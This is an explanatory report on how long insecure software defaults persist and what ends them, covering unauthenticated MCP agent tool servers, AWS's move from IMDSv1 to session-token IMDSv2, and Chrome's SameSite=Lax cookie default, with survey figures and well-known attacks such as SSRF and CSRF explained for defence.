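# How long insecure defaults survive in agent tool protocols, and what changes them

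## Insecure defaults, agent tool protocols and how to time a change

An insecure default is a setting that leaves a system open to a known attack unless someone changes it. Examples include a router that ships with the password "admin" and a database that accepts connections from the whole internet as soon as it starts. In 1975 the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder proposed a remedy they called fail-safe defaults, which holds that a system should refuse access unless a specific rule permits it.

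Insecure defaults have recently appeared in agent tool protocols, the shared formats through which AI applications find and call outside tools and data. The main one is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. It spread quickly. Its main software libraries were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the release notes for the version of 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Security settings lagged behind. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) located 7,973 live servers on the internet and found that 40.55% of them offered their tools to any caller without authentication. Makers of browsers, cloud platforms and databases have also had to deal with insecure defaults in widely used software, and their experience gives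 some idea of how long such defaults last and what ends them.

### Why operators leave defaults alone

Operators, the people or companies that run a piece of software, often leave a setting alone once the software works. Ruohonen (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 148 papers on safe and secure defaults and collected the usual explanations for this. Some operators lack the knowledge or skill to change a setting. Some treat the default as advice, assuming the maker chose something reasonable. Others fear that a stricter value will break a working system. In one of the studies, 83.2% of students had not changed their passwords. In another, participants were happy with two-factor authentication when registration set it up for them, but would not have gone through the steps later.

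Ruohonen also cautions that most of these claims about human behaviour lack robust evidence, and cites a study of wireless networks whose owners often changed the defaults. Even so, a maker who changes a default reaches every new user, including those who would never look for advice.

Professionals seem to be no exception. *An Empirical Analysis of HTTPS Configuration Security* (2021) found that when many websites shared an encryption configuration, a hosting provider had in nearly all cases applied it to all of its customers. The researchers had expected to find large groups of sites that had copied their settings from guides and forum answers. Operators of most individually managed servers struggled to configure them securely. Operators were moving to platforms that configured encryption for them, rather than getting better at doing it themselves.

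### One tool call, from model to server and back

An MCP host is the AI application the user sees, such as Claude Desktop or a code editor. It runs one or more MCP clients, and each client sends requests to exactly one MCP server, the program that offers the tools. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host enforces consent and security policy. It also keeps the full conversation, so each server receives only the context it needs.

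Suppose a user asks for the weather in New York. The example in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the current specification, runs as follows:

1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server answers with a tool named `get_weather`, a one-line description and a schema that requires one text field, the location.
2. The model reads the description alongside the user's question, decides that the tool fits and supplies the argument "New York".
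3. The client puts the tool's name and the argument into a `tools/call` message and sends it to the server. The message uses JSON-RPC, a text format that pairs each request with a reply by number.
4. The server runs its own code and replies with a line of text: 72°F, partly cloudy.
5. The client hands the result to the model, which writes the answer.

A tool call can run without the user's approval. The specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call and that applications show a confirmation prompt, but it requires neither. This hardly matters for a weather report, but the same steps can delete a file or change a customer record if the server offers a tool for it. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, points out that the code behind a server's name runs with the user's credentials, network position and file system.

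### Servers started locally and servers reached over HTTP

The transport determines who can send messages to a server. The Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) defines a transport in which the client launches the server as a subprocess on the user's own machine, and the two exchange messages, one per line, over standard input and output. This requires no network port, so someone on another machine has nothing to connect to. Claude Desktop starts the filesystem server this way to get access to local files. Zhou and colleagues place such a server inside the same trust boundary as the host, so the risk depends on which program the client will start.

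Under the Streamable HTTP transport, the server is an independent process that can handle many clients and receives each message as a separate web request to a single address. The official server of Sentry, an error-monitoring company, uses this transport and runs on Sentry's own platform. Model Context Protocol documentation uses it as the example of a "remote" server and the filesystem server as the example of a "local" one. Anyone who can reach a remote server's address can send a `tools/call`, so the server needs a way to distinguish legitimate callers from others.

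An HTTP server can also run on a developer's laptop, where its owner may assume that only programs on that laptop can reach it. That assumption is wrong if the server listens on all network interfaces (0.0.0.0) instead of only on localhost (127.0.0.1), the address a machine uses for itself. It can also fail through DNS rebinding, an attack in which a website changes the IP address its domain name points to so that a visitor's browser contacts a private machine. A server can defend against this attack by checking the request's `Origin` header, which identifies the website that caused the request.

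### What a specification can demand, and who sets the default

*Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines the capitalized words that Internet specifications use to state requirements. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD lets an implementer deviate for a valid reason, after weighing the full implications. MAY and OPTIONAL leave the choice to the implementer. Bradner added that the security effects of ignoring a MUST or a SHOULD "may be very subtle", and that most implementers will not have had the experience that produced the specification.

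MCP's rules for HTTP servers range from mandatory to optional. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), a server MUST validate the `Origin` header, SHOULD listen only on localhost when it runs locally, and SHOULD authenticate every connection. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization OPTIONAL. Its strict requirements apply only to servers that support authorization, which MUST, for instance, check that an access token was issued for them and no other server. Zhou and colleagues describe OAuth, a standard that lets users grant a program limited access to their account on another service, as mandatory for HTTP since March 2025, but the current text is weaker. The *Tools* page says that servers MUST "implement proper access controls" but does not define them, so the operator of a public weather service could reasonably say that none are needed.

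Even a MUST in a specification changes nothing until somebody writes the code, and specification writers are only one of the parties who can set a default. Sometimes they set one directly. For example, a tool's schema may refer to another document on the internet, and the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) allows software to offer automatic fetching of such documents only if the feature is off by default.

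More often the decision is made in the software development kit (SDK), the library most developers use to implement a protocol and whose defaults they inherit. In February 2026 Kehrlann (2026) proposed adding `Origin` validation to MCP's Java SDK with default behaviour that "stays permissive", so the check runs only if a developer supplies a validator. The specification makes the check an absolute requirement, but in the library it became a secure option, meaning that the safer behaviour is available but someone has to turn it on.

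The client product, such as Claude Desktop, controls another set of defaults, including whether a prompt appears before a tool runs. The operator comes last and can override many of the earlier choices, making the setup safer or less safe. In practice, operators seem to keep the defaults they receive. Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry and traced most of the exposure to three recurring lines of code, which make a server listen on all interfaces, accept requests from any website, or run without authentication. Kraishan recommends fixing the frameworks first because current templates and frameworks make these the easiest options.

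### Five dates

To compare a browser cookie with an MCP server, one needs milestones that mean the same thing in both cases. Five will do.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Flaw publicly known | Someone publishes the attack in enough detail for vendors to act on it |
| Secure option available | The safer behaviour exists, but someone has to turn it on |
| Default change | New deployments get the safer behaviour unless someone turns it off |
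| Removal | The software refuses the old behaviour, which no longer works |
| Insecure share below 10% | Fewer than one deployment in ten still has the insecure behaviour |

Changing a default does not by itself affect the installed base, the deployments that already exist when the change happens. These become safer only as their operators update, rebuild or retire them, so the insecure share tends to fall gradually. Removal does affect the installed base, but it breaks whatever still depends on the old behaviour. Some histories lack one or more of the five dates, and the dates can come in a different order. A vendor may never remove the old behaviour, or may wait until the share is so low that hardly anyone will notice. The 10% line is a convention, and a tenth of a large population can still be many machines.

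MCP's change of transport gives a sense of how long it takes to replace part of the protocol, although the change was not primarily about security. The March 2025 version introduced Streamable HTTP to replace an older transport, HTTP+SSE. The maintainers formally deprecated HTTP+SSE only in July 2026, and gave it a further year. The earliest it can be removed is therefore about 28 months after its replacement arrived, and the protocol itself is barely two years old.

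### Supports, uses, enforces

The share of deployments counted as insecure depends heavily on whether a survey measures support, use or enforcement of the safe behaviour. A deployment *supports* the behaviour if it is capable of it, *uses* it if it behaves that way in ordinary operation, and *enforces* it if it rejects anyone who does not comply. Each condition is harder to meet than the one before, so the insecure share is lowest when the survey counts support and highest when it counts enforcement.

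OPC UA, a protocol for industrial machinery, has security built into its design. But *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA* (2020) reports an internet-wide scan in which 92% of the 1,114 reachable deployments had a deficient configuration and 26% had communication security switched off completely. A library can likewise support a new protocol version without using it by default. All four main SDKs for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) supported the July 2026 revision on the day of its release, but nothing in the new version of the TypeScript SDK sends the new format by default, according to its beta documentation, *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*. Servers can also advertise security features without enforcing them. Among 1,118 MCP servers that advertised an address for OAuth registration, Zhou and colleagues found 32 invalid cases that required no authentication, which a survey of advertised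 features would have counted as secure.

The choice of which servers to study matters just as much. Kraishan's scan flagged unauthenticated network exposure in 9.57% of servers, or 6.83% after correcting for false alarms, compared with 40.55% for Zhou and colleagues. Both figures date from 2026 and concern MCP, but Kraishan's puts it already under the 10% line, while Zhou and colleagues' puts it at about four times that level. Kraishan searched for lines that suggest exposure in source code from a registry that also lists many packages for local installation. Such a search would probably miss a server whose author never wrote any login code. Zhou and colleagues contacted live servers that internet search engines had already indexed.

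The live count is the better guide to the danger to remote services, though most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. However, one gave access to more than 5,000 internal customer records.

### Four levers, and the trouble with giving them credit

A lever is a force that can change a default. One is the **breaking change**, a new version that older software can't work with until someone modifies that software. MCP's July 2026 revision is an example because it removed the opening handshake and the session identifiers that earlier versions relied on. The effect of a breaking change depends on the libraries. Microsoft (2026) promised that version 2.0 of the C# SDK would not force anyone to stop using their existing clients and servers, so a breaking change in the protocol does not necessarily disrupt running deployments.

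A **vendor mandate** is a requirement set by a company whose product others must work with, such as a browser, a cloud or an AI application. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* reports over 950 MCP servers in the directory of its Claude assistant. If Anthropic required every listed server to demand a login, that would be a vendor mandate, but it would not directly bind servers outside the directory.

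An **incident** is an attack or leak that does visible harm. The standard example is Mirai, a network of hijacked internet-connected devices that came to light in 2016. Devices of this kind were notorious for weak factory passwords. **Regulation** imposes a legal duty, such as a ban on selling devices that all share one password. Ruohonen notes that recent cybersecurity rules mandate secure defaults.

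The causes of a change in insecure defaults are hard to separate because several usually occur close together. If an attack makes the news, a vendor announces a deadline and legislators take up the subject, any of them could have contributed when the insecure share falls a year later. One can also lead to another. If an incident prompts a mandate and the mandate gets operators to change, both were necessary, and there is little use in ranking them. Announced deadlines also make the timing harder to interpret, because careful operators act early and the decline then appears to precede its cause.

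The share of open servers can fall even when nobody repairs any. If 400 of 1,000 servers are open, the share is 40%. If 3,100 new servers are then added, all with a login, the share drops below 10% while the same 400 remain open. Configurations improved in a somewhat similar way when websites moved to hosting platforms, even though the operators had learned nothing.

Neglect is another confounder. Kraishan found high-severity weaknesses in 44.2% of the 308 servers that still declared MCP's deprecated transport, compared with 12.3% of those on its replacement, and interpreted the old transport as a sign of older, less maintained code. If those servers disappear when the transport does, the average will improve and the breaking change will appear to have improved security, even though some of them might have gone offline anyway.

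The most useful evidence comes from interventions that affected some deployments but not others during the same period, or from deadlines that a vendor postponed. If a decline in insecure deployments stalls when the deadline is postponed, that suggests the deadline was causing the decline. Without either kind of evidence, the order of events can rule out an intervention as the cause more easily than it can prove that one worked.

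## Cloud metadata services: Amazon's move to required session tokens

Amazon's hardening of its cloud metadata service affected only some machines, which makes it useful for separating the effects of different measures against insecure defaults. Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud division, released a safer version of the service in 2019 but left the old version switched on. From 2023 it made the safer version the default for certain new virtual machines but did not change existing ones. In 2025 about half of the machines in the main yearly survey still accepted the old version.

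### What the metadata service gives a virtual machine

AWS rents out virtual machines, called instances, through EC2. Programs on an instance often need facts about the machine, such as its hostname or network interfaces, and may need credentials for other AWS services, for example to read files from storage. The metadata service provides both at a fixed IP address, 169.254.169.254, which only software on that instance can reach. According to AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*, the 2019 post that introduced the safer version, the service spared developers from writing credentials into their code or copying them to each machine. The credentials are temporary, and AWS replaces them frequently.

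These credentials carry the permissions of the instance's role, which the operator chooses. *State of Cloud Security* (2024), a survey by the cloud monitoring company Datadog, found that 17.6% of the instances it covered had roles with excessive access to data, such as permission to read every storage bucket in the account.

Under the original version, IMDSv1, a program gets metadata by sending an ordinary web request to the address. It needs no password, on the assumption that anything able to reach the address belongs on the machine. Developers who trust every request that arrives through localhost make a similar assumption.

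Server-side request forgery (SSRF) breaks that assumption. In an SSRF attack, an outsider gets a web application to send a request to an address the outsider chooses. Suppose an application shows a preview of any link a user submits. If the link points to the metadata address, the application fetches its own instance's metadata, and the preview may contain the instance's credentials. Attackers commonly steal cloud credentials this way, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Misconfiguration Spotlight* (2023). They can then use the role's permissions elsewhere in the AWS account without breaking into the machine.

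### How version 2 blocks the request

Under IMDSv2, a program must first send the metadata service a PUT request, a type of web request that normally uploads data. The service replies with a secret token that lasts up to six hours and works only from that instance. The program includes the token in a header of each later request. Because the program gets the token itself, nobody has to distribute it in advance.

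Much of the protection against SSRF comes from requiring a PUT request to get a session token. A flawed application typically fetches a link with a GET request, the type a browser sends to load a page. An attacker who controls only the link can't change that to a PUT request or attach a token to a later request. Requiring a fixed header on every request would be simpler, but AWS considered it weaker because its analysts had found many SSRF flaws that let attackers set their own headers. They concluded that the PUT request and the token together protect against the vast majority of real SSRF flaws, but not all.

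IMDSv2 has two further protections against misconfigured proxies and routers. Reverse proxies, which pass outside requests to internal servers, normally add an `X-Forwarded-For` header containing the original caller's address. IMDSv2 refuses to issue a token when a request has that header. The second protection, the hop limit, covers instances that someone has accidentally set up as routers. Each router reduces a counter in the packet by one and discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. IMDSv2 sends the token with a counter of 1 by default, so the token reaches programs on the instance but is discarded before it can leave.

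The hop limit can also interfere with legitimate software. Many operators run programs in containers, isolated environments that may be one network hop further from the metadata service, so the token never reaches them. AWS recommends a limit of 2 for machines that run containers in *Configure instance metadata options for new instances*.

Version 2 does not stop malicious code already running on the instance, because that code can request a token like any other program. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) describes malware that spreads through software packages and looks for credentials in the metadata service.

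### From the first warnings to partial defaults

The security blog christophetd described the attack in 2017. In September 2018, Scott Piper warned on Twitter that abuse of the service was "becoming a weekly occurrence", and in April 2019, Jon Hencinski posted a simulated attack on Twitter. By then, AWS had offered the service for about a decade.

The 2019 breach of the US bank Capital One made the weakness famous. According to *EC2 IMDSv1 enabled*, documentation for the open-source security scanner cloud-audit, an attacker used SSRF through a misconfigured web application firewall (a filter that sits in front of a website) to obtain temporary credentials from the metadata service, and reached 100 million customer records. Senator Ron Wyden then wrote to Amazon to ask how many customers SSRF attackers had compromised in the previous two years, and what guidance the company had given about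 the risk to its metadata service.

AWS released IMDSv2 on 19 November 2019 (*Announcing Updates to Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service*, 2019). Press coverage such as PortSwigger's *‘Belt and suspenders’ protections added to metadata services* linked the new protection to Capital One. AWS's own post did not mention the bank, although the first weakness it discussed was a misconfigured web application firewall. The company also called version 1 "fully secure" and promised to keep supporting it. Operators could require version 2 on new or running instances, but both versions were on by default.

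AWS changed the defaults in pieces, and several of the steps only gave operators a new setting:

| Date | Step | Who gets the safer behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | IMDSv2 becomes available | Operators who require it on an instance |
| October 2022 | A machine image can require version 2 | Users of images whose makers set the flag |
| March 2023 | Amazon Linux 2023 requires version 2 | Anyone who launches that image, unless they override it |
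| November 2023 | Quick Start launches in the web console require version 2 | Anyone who launches an instance that way |
| March 2024 | An account can make version 2 its default | Accounts that choose it, region by region |
| Mid-2024 (announced) | New instance types default to version 2 | Anyone who picks one of those types |
| December 2024 | One policy can set the default across many accounts | Organizations that adopt such a policy |
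| February 2026 | An account can refuse launches that allow version 1 | Accounts that turn this on |

A machine image is the template used to start an instance, and it includes the operating system. AWS (2022) announced the image flag on 3 October 2022, the month after the first survey of how many instances required version 2. Afterward, SUSE coordinated with AWS to begin setting the flag on its new distributions (SUSE, *Image Changes in AWS EC2 for IMDS Access*), and the Fedora Project proposed doing the same for its images.

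AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023) gives a history and a plan. It promised the account-level default for February 2024, and AWS released it on 25 March (AWS, 2024). The dates of the last two steps in the table come from AWS's *Document history for the Amazon EC2 User Guide*. The account-level setting helped security teams, but someone still had to find it and turn it on in each region. christophetd welcomed it but complained that it "still leaves us with insecure defaults by default".

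It is less clear what changed in mid-2024. AWS had promised only to make version 2 the default on new instance types, and said customers could switch version 1 back on without restarting the machine. SUSE took this to mean that new types would support only version 2. Later AWS material is inconsistent. AWS's *Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) v2* uses mid-2024 as the cutoff, and warns that instances from before then may still have version 1. However, the table of defaults in AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* does not distinguish between instance types. It shows that a new instance accepts both versions if the launch settings, the account and the image all leave the choice open. Tafani-Dereeper (2025), in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, also observed that newly created instances often still allowed both. So even if AWS changed the default for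 new types on schedule, it did not change it for every new instance.

AWS does not appear to have set a date for removing version 1. The closest it has come is *Deprecated in AL2027*, which covers a preview of the next Amazon Linux. Instances launched from that image will require version 2 by default, as they already do with the 2023 edition, but operators will still be able to enable version 1. A later edition is "likely to enforce IMDSv2-only", which would end version 1 only on Amazon Linux, and AWS has given no date for it. The February 2026 setting lets customers prevent version 1 from being re-enabled in their own accounts where it is already disabled, but according to AWS it does not change the version on existing instances.

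The flaw was public by 2017, and Amazon released the secure option in November 2019. It first made that option the default in March 2023, 40 months later, for one machine image. Amazon has not removed the insecure option.

### How many instances enforce version 2

Datadog's surveys provide the best measure of how the installed base changed. Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022) reports that 93% of instances did not enforce version 2 in September 2022, so 7% did. Datadog Security Labs' *From Detection to Enforcement* (2024) reports that the share enforcing it rose to 21% in 2023 and 32% in 2024. In 2025 it was one in two, according to Tafani-Dereeper. The insecure share therefore fell from 93% to about 50% in three years, a half-life of a little over three years. The 2026 edition gives no figure.

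The samples are large but not random. The 2022 survey covered more than 600 organizations that used Datadog's cloud security product. By 2024 the sample had grown to thousands and included customers of Datadog's general monitoring and logging products. Some of the early rise could reflect this change, and the direction of any bias is unclear. Companies that pay for security monitoring probably configure their machines more carefully than average, so the true share for all of AWS may be lower.

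Enforcement also varied widely between customers. In 2024, 22% of organizations enforced version 2 on none of their instances and 23% on all of them. The average organization enforced it on 47% of its instances, up from 25% a year earlier. Across all organizations combined, 32% of instances had it enforced, which implies that organizations with many instances lagged behind those with fewer.

Age made a larger difference. In the 2024 survey, 42% of running instances launched in the previous two weeks enforced version 2, compared with only 10% of those more than a year old. Operators can require version 2 on a running machine without rebuilding it, so they could have switched most of the old instances but hadn't. Even among the newest machines, a majority remained open to the old attack nearly five years after the secure option appeared.

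Operators delay enforcing version 2 partly because they fear breaking programs that still depend on version 1. Such a program would lose access to its metadata and perhaps its credentials. To avoid this, according to Datadog Security Labs, a company has to find the programs that still call version 1, work out which team owns each of them, and have that team update and redeploy the code before anyone changes the setting. AWS counts version 1 requests for each instance, but on a machine with many containers the count doesn't show which container sent them.

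Most instances, though, seem to have been ready to require version 2. Datadog found that 70% had used only version 2 in the two weeks before its 2024 survey, more than twice the share that enforced it. New versions of the AWS software libraries request tokens automatically, so operators could migrate without noticing. They then left version 1 available to attackers, although their own programs no longer needed it. Datadog concluded that these instances could have enforced version 2 without disruption, which may be a little optimistic. The survey relied on logs of calls to AWS, which show how a program obtained its credentials but would probably miss a script that only reads the hostname. Two weeks is also too short to reliably catch a job that runs once a month.

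### Defaults at Azure and Google Cloud

Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud also run metadata services, and both require a special header on requests by default. Datadog considers these protections analogous to IMDSv2, but AWS judged this kind of fixed value to be weaker than a session token because some SSRF flaws let an attacker add the header. Six years after AWS designed its stronger protection, about half of the surveyed machines still lacked it. The header therefore better protects operators who never change their settings, because they do not have to turn it on.

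Azure's record is worse for its AI services. An application can prove its identity to a hosted AI model with a long-lived key, a fixed string that works for anyone who holds it, or with a managed identity, which supplies short-lived credentials much as a metadata service does. When a customer creates a resource in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI services, Azure generates long-lived keys automatically. Datadog found in 2026 that 97% of "Azure organizations", apparently meaning those that used the AI service, had not changed this default. Thieves who steal such keys can readily resell access to the models.

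Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) gives a similar figure, with 94% of Azure OpenAI deployments still relying on keys. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because Orca counted deployments and Datadog counted organizations, but both suggest that almost everyone keeps the keys Azure creates.

On Amazon's equivalent service, Bedrock, only 17% of organizations used the dedicated long-lived keys. The default can't be credited with the whole difference, because the Azure figure counts keys that are available and the Bedrock figure counts keys in use. Nearly half of the organizations using Google's Gemini also had long-lived keys for it, so convenience matters too. The number of customers exposed to Azure's default is growing, as the share of organizations using Azure's AI services rose from 11% to 16% between September 2025 and September 2026.

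### Breach, option or default change

AWS released the secure option within months of the Capital One breach and a senator's questions. That timing is consistent with the breach having prompted the release. AWS may have started work earlier, and it never publicly credited the incident, but researchers had been issuing warnings since 2017, and AWS had released nothing comparable in those two years.

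The breach and the option explain little of the later adoption. From November 2019, operators had a famous example of the danger and a free fix, but nearly three years later only 7% of instances required session tokens. Datadog blamed the lack of a secure default, and the next three years support that view. Enforcement rose by about 14 percentage points a year after September 2022, compared with roughly 2.5 points a year before. The faster growth began just as AWS introduced the image flag and then the first image that used it.

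There are other possible explanations. New practices often spread slowly at first and faster later, even without a push. AWS published a migration guide in September 2023, and Datadog itself credits wider awareness along with the new defaults. Annual figures are also too coarse to isolate the effect of one step. The share rose 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 11 the next year, which included the account-level default, and about 18 the year after. Houston Hopkins, a cloud security practitioner quoted in the 2024 survey, called AWS's safer defaults the most effective change so far but expected enforcement to level off soon, which had not happened a year later.

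The difference between old and new instances is stronger evidence because it compares machines in the same survey at the same time. If awareness alone had driven the change, old instances should have improved more than they did, since operators could have fixed running machines too. The share was 42% among new instances and 10% among old ones, as one would expect if change came mainly at launch. This does not prove that AWS's automatic defaults were responsible. A cautious security team could produce the same pattern by requiring version 2 in its own launch templates and leaving older machines alone for fear of an outage. It is unknown how much of the 42% came from AWS's choices and how much from customers'.

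Amazon made a broader default change in its storage service. Since April 2023, AWS has blocked public access to every new storage bucket unless the customer removes the block, but the change did not apply to existing buckets. According to Datadog, the share of buckets with a block in place rose from 73% in 2023 to 79% in 2024, and by 2025 Tafani-Dereeper described adoption as plateauing. Companies tend to keep a bucket for as long as they need its data, but they often replace a virtual machine when they update its software, so a new default has more chances to reach virtual machines. Even so, the 10% figure for year-old instances shows that a new default has little effect on machines that nobody replaces.

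## Browser cookies: SameSite and the abandoned third-party cookie ban

When a browser maker tightens the default rules for cookies, the change applies to every site its users visit, including sites that nobody has maintained for years. Amazon's new defaults, by contrast, reached only newly launched virtual machines. Google tightened Chrome's cookie defaults in 2020 to block forged requests from one website to another. It also promised to end third-party cookies, which advertisers use to follow people across the web, but dropped that plan in July 2024 after several delays.

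### A forged bank transfer

A cookie is a short piece of text that a website stores in the browser, which sends it back with later requests. Websites use cookies to keep track of who has logged in. After a customer logs in to a bank, the browser attaches the bank's cookie to every request to the bank, and the bank treats those requests as the customer's own.

Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) works because browsers traditionally attached a site's cookies to requests sent to that site, no matter which website caused them. *Cross-Site Request Forgery*, Filippo's 2025 guide for web developers, gives the example of a money transfer. A customer who is still logged in to their bank opens an attacker's page. The page contains a form addressed to the bank, with hidden fields that name the attacker as the recipient and 1,000,000 as the amount. When the page submits the form, the browser adds the customer's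 cookie and the bank makes the transfer. The attacker never learns the cookie and does not need to see the bank's reply.

A bank can defend against this with a CSRF token, a random value that it places in its forms and checks when they come back. The attacker's page can't supply the value. However, developers have to add the token to every form, and a single omission leaves an opening. The problem was public by 2006, when, according to *The State of the SameSite* (Khodayari and Pellegrino, 2022), Johns and colleagues proposed a program between the browser and the web that removed cookies from cross-site requests the user had not initiated. Its reach was limited because users had to install it themselves.

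### Strict, Lax and None

SameSite is a label that a website can put on a cookie to tell the browser when to send it. For the bank's cookie, the three values work as follows:

| Value | Customer follows a link from another site to the bank | Another site submits a POST form to the bank | Another site embeds a page or image from the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Not sent | Not sent | Not sent |
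| Lax | Sent | Not sent | Not sent |
| None | Sent | Sent | Sent |

Lax would stop the forged transfer because the browser would send the form without a cookie, and the bank would treat the request as coming from someone who is not logged in. A customer who follows a link to the bank stays logged in. This compromise relies on the convention that GET requests, which browsers use for links, only retrieve data, while POST requests can change it. If a bank carried out transfers through GET requests, Lax would not protect it.

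Before 2020, browsers treated a cookie with no stated SameSite value as None, so sites had to opt in to SameSite's protection. West (2022) proposed in *cookie-incrementalism* that browsers treat an unlabelled cookie as Lax and let developers who needed cross-site cookies ask for them with None. Chrome also requires a None cookie to carry the `Secure` label, which restricts it to encrypted connections.

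### Chrome's rollout and its two-minute exception

Google added SameSite to Chrome in April 2016 and began warning developers about cookies that didn't specify it in September 2019. The following month it turned on the Lax default for half the users of Chrome's earliest test versions, according to *SameSite Updates*, Chromium's log of the rollout. It postponed a wider test after feedback from users and business customers. Enforcement in the regular version of Chrome began in the week of 17 February 2020 and reached more users in March.

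On 3 April Google rolled the change back. Chromium Blog's *Temporarily rolling back SameSite Cookie Changes* (2020) cited COVID-19 and the need to keep websites that provided essential services stable. Mike West of Google also described problems with the change itself, in a message that Veditz (2020), of Mozilla, replied to in May. West wrote that Chrome had turned on the default for about half of its regular users, then withdrew it "due to some unexpected breakage at a particularly bad time".

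Google resumed the rollout on 14 July, as Chromium Blog's *Resuming SameSite Cookie Changes in July* (2020) had announced seven weeks earlier. On 11 August, 52 months after the secure option appeared, Google raised the target to all users of Chrome 80 and later. The pause accounted for little more than three of those months.

Google made several concessions to software that depended on the old behaviour. Companies could restore it on the computers they managed until at least July 2021. Android apps that display web pages through Chrome's engine would get the new default only when their developers updated them for Android 12. An exception called Lax+POST weakened security the most. It means Chrome still sends an unlabelled cookie with a POST request from another site if the cookie is at most two minutes old and the request takes the user to the receiving site.

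The exception exists for single sign-on, which lets a person log in to one website through an account at another. Some login services send the user back with a POST request, and the receiving website needs the cookie it set moments earlier to complete the login. The exception also leaves a bank customer who logged in a minute ago open to the forged transfer. Chromium's *SameSite Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* calls it "purely a temporary solution" but gives no date for its removal.

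### Firefox and Safari tried the default and withdrew it

By May 2020 Mozilla had turned on the Lax default for everyone using Nightly, the daily test version of Firefox, and Veditz reported that Mozilla was tracking sites that broke. Gögge (2021) announced the change for Firefox 96 in *Intent to ship*. Mozilla soon restricted it to early beta versions again, and later closed the public task for it, baku's *Enable sameSite=lax by default*, without completing it. A developer explained in a comment on the task that too many websites had broken. Firefox still treated unlabelled cookies as None, and Mozilla had no plans to try again in 2025.

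The repairs that websites had already made for Chrome were not enough for Firefox to adopt the Lax default. A Mozilla engineer quoted by Willison (2024) said the default was not practical without the two-minute exception because it would break many websites. With the exception, many of the attacks would remain possible. Apparently, a fair number of websites had never adapted to Lax and worked in Chrome only because of the exception.

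Mozilla prioritized Total Cookie Protection, which keeps a separate set of cookies for each website the user visits. If an attacker's page opens a background connection to the bank, Firefox does not send the cookies from the customer's own visits there. Include Security's *Cross-Site WebSocket Hijacking Exploitation in 2025* (2025) explains that this stops one kind of cross-site attack even when the cookie is set to SameSite=None. It should not stop the forged transfer, though, because submitting the form takes the customer to the bank's own site, where the browser uses the bank's normal cookies.

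Apple tried making Lax the default in 2024, in the test versions of iOS 18 and macOS Sequoia. Wolfe (2024), in *Update remaining tests to conform to new SameSite=Lax by default cookie behavior*, confirmed that the change was intentional. The same day, Chon (2024), in *iOS 18 does not allow a client application to specify SameSite=None*, reported that it had broken a company's login system. The company's app stored a login cookie directly on the phone through an Apple interface that accepted only Lax and Strict. The app had therefore relied on cookies with no SameSite value being treated as None, and it had no way to opt out of the new default.

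Apple released iOS 18.0 without fixing the problem, and another developer reported "significant customer impact". On 3 October 2024 Wolfe announced that iOS 18.0.1 had restored the old default. Later that month Viduya (2024) opened a task, *Undo test changes expecting SameSite=Lax cookies by default*, to change the tests back. web.dev's *SameSite cookies explained* lists only two of the main browsers, Chrome and Microsoft's Edge, as defaulting to Lax.

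### Websites that chose a value and websites that did not

Khodayari and Pellegrino measured how websites responded to Chrome's change. They took a list of the 500,000 most popular sites and retrieved copies of the sites' cookie settings from the Internet Archive, at three-month intervals from June 2019 to March 2021. They checked the archived data against live visits and found little difference. In March 2021 they had data for about 430,000 sites:

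| Cookie setting, March 2021 | Sites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No value | 347,251 | 80.7% |
| Lax | 61,002 | 14.2% |
| Strict | 1,854 | 0.4% |
| None | 18,640 | 4.3% |
| Invalid value, such as a typing error | 1,430 | 0.3% |

Khodayari and Pellegrino put the share of None at 3.7%, apparently because they divided by all 500,000 sites, including those they had no data for. Archive crawlers also do not log in, so the cookies in the study may differ from those that matter most for CSRF.

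About 15% of the sites had chosen protection, and another 81% had it only if the visitor's browser supplied it. Within a year of the full rollout, about 4% of the sites had cross-site cookies switched on in Chrome, well below the 10% line. In Firefox or Safari the share was about 85%, because those browsers treated unlabelled cookies as None. Their other cookie restrictions block some cross-site attacks, so 85% overstates the danger to their users.

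Popular websites opted out more often. SameSite=None appeared on 8.1% of the top 10,000 sites and 18% of the top 1,000, where it was the most common explicit choice. Many large sites probably needed it because they are more likely to offer logins, videos or advertising that other websites embed.

Websites responded mainly to the approaching deadline. The number that set an explicit SameSite value tripled around the first rollout in early 2020 and rose by 19% around the second. Growth then slowed considerably. *Fetch Me If You Can* (2026) summarizes another study, which followed 5,000 popular sites from January to March 2020. The share of sites without a value fell from 98% to 90%. About 4% of sites fully adopted SameSite, and about 4% set None to keep the old behaviour.

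Web Almanac's *Cookies*, a newer survey, covers the million most popular websites in July 2025. It counts individual cookies, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the counts of sites. First-party cookies come from the site the user is visiting. Five years after Chrome's change, 66% of them on desktop still had no SameSite value, which left the decision to the browser. Another 19% were set to Lax, 3% to Strict and 11% to None.

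### What the Lax default broke, and what it missed

To find out what the Lax default broke, Khodayari and Pellegrino created accounts on 211 popular websites and examined 633 cross-site requests that relied on unlabelled cookies. They identified the requests before the second rollout and tested them again in February 2021. By then developers had repaired 81% of them, and the other 19% no longer worked. Advertising and tracking requests made up 93 of the 120 failures. Of 81 single sign-on requests, only one was still broken, perhaps because users notice a failed login at once and complain.

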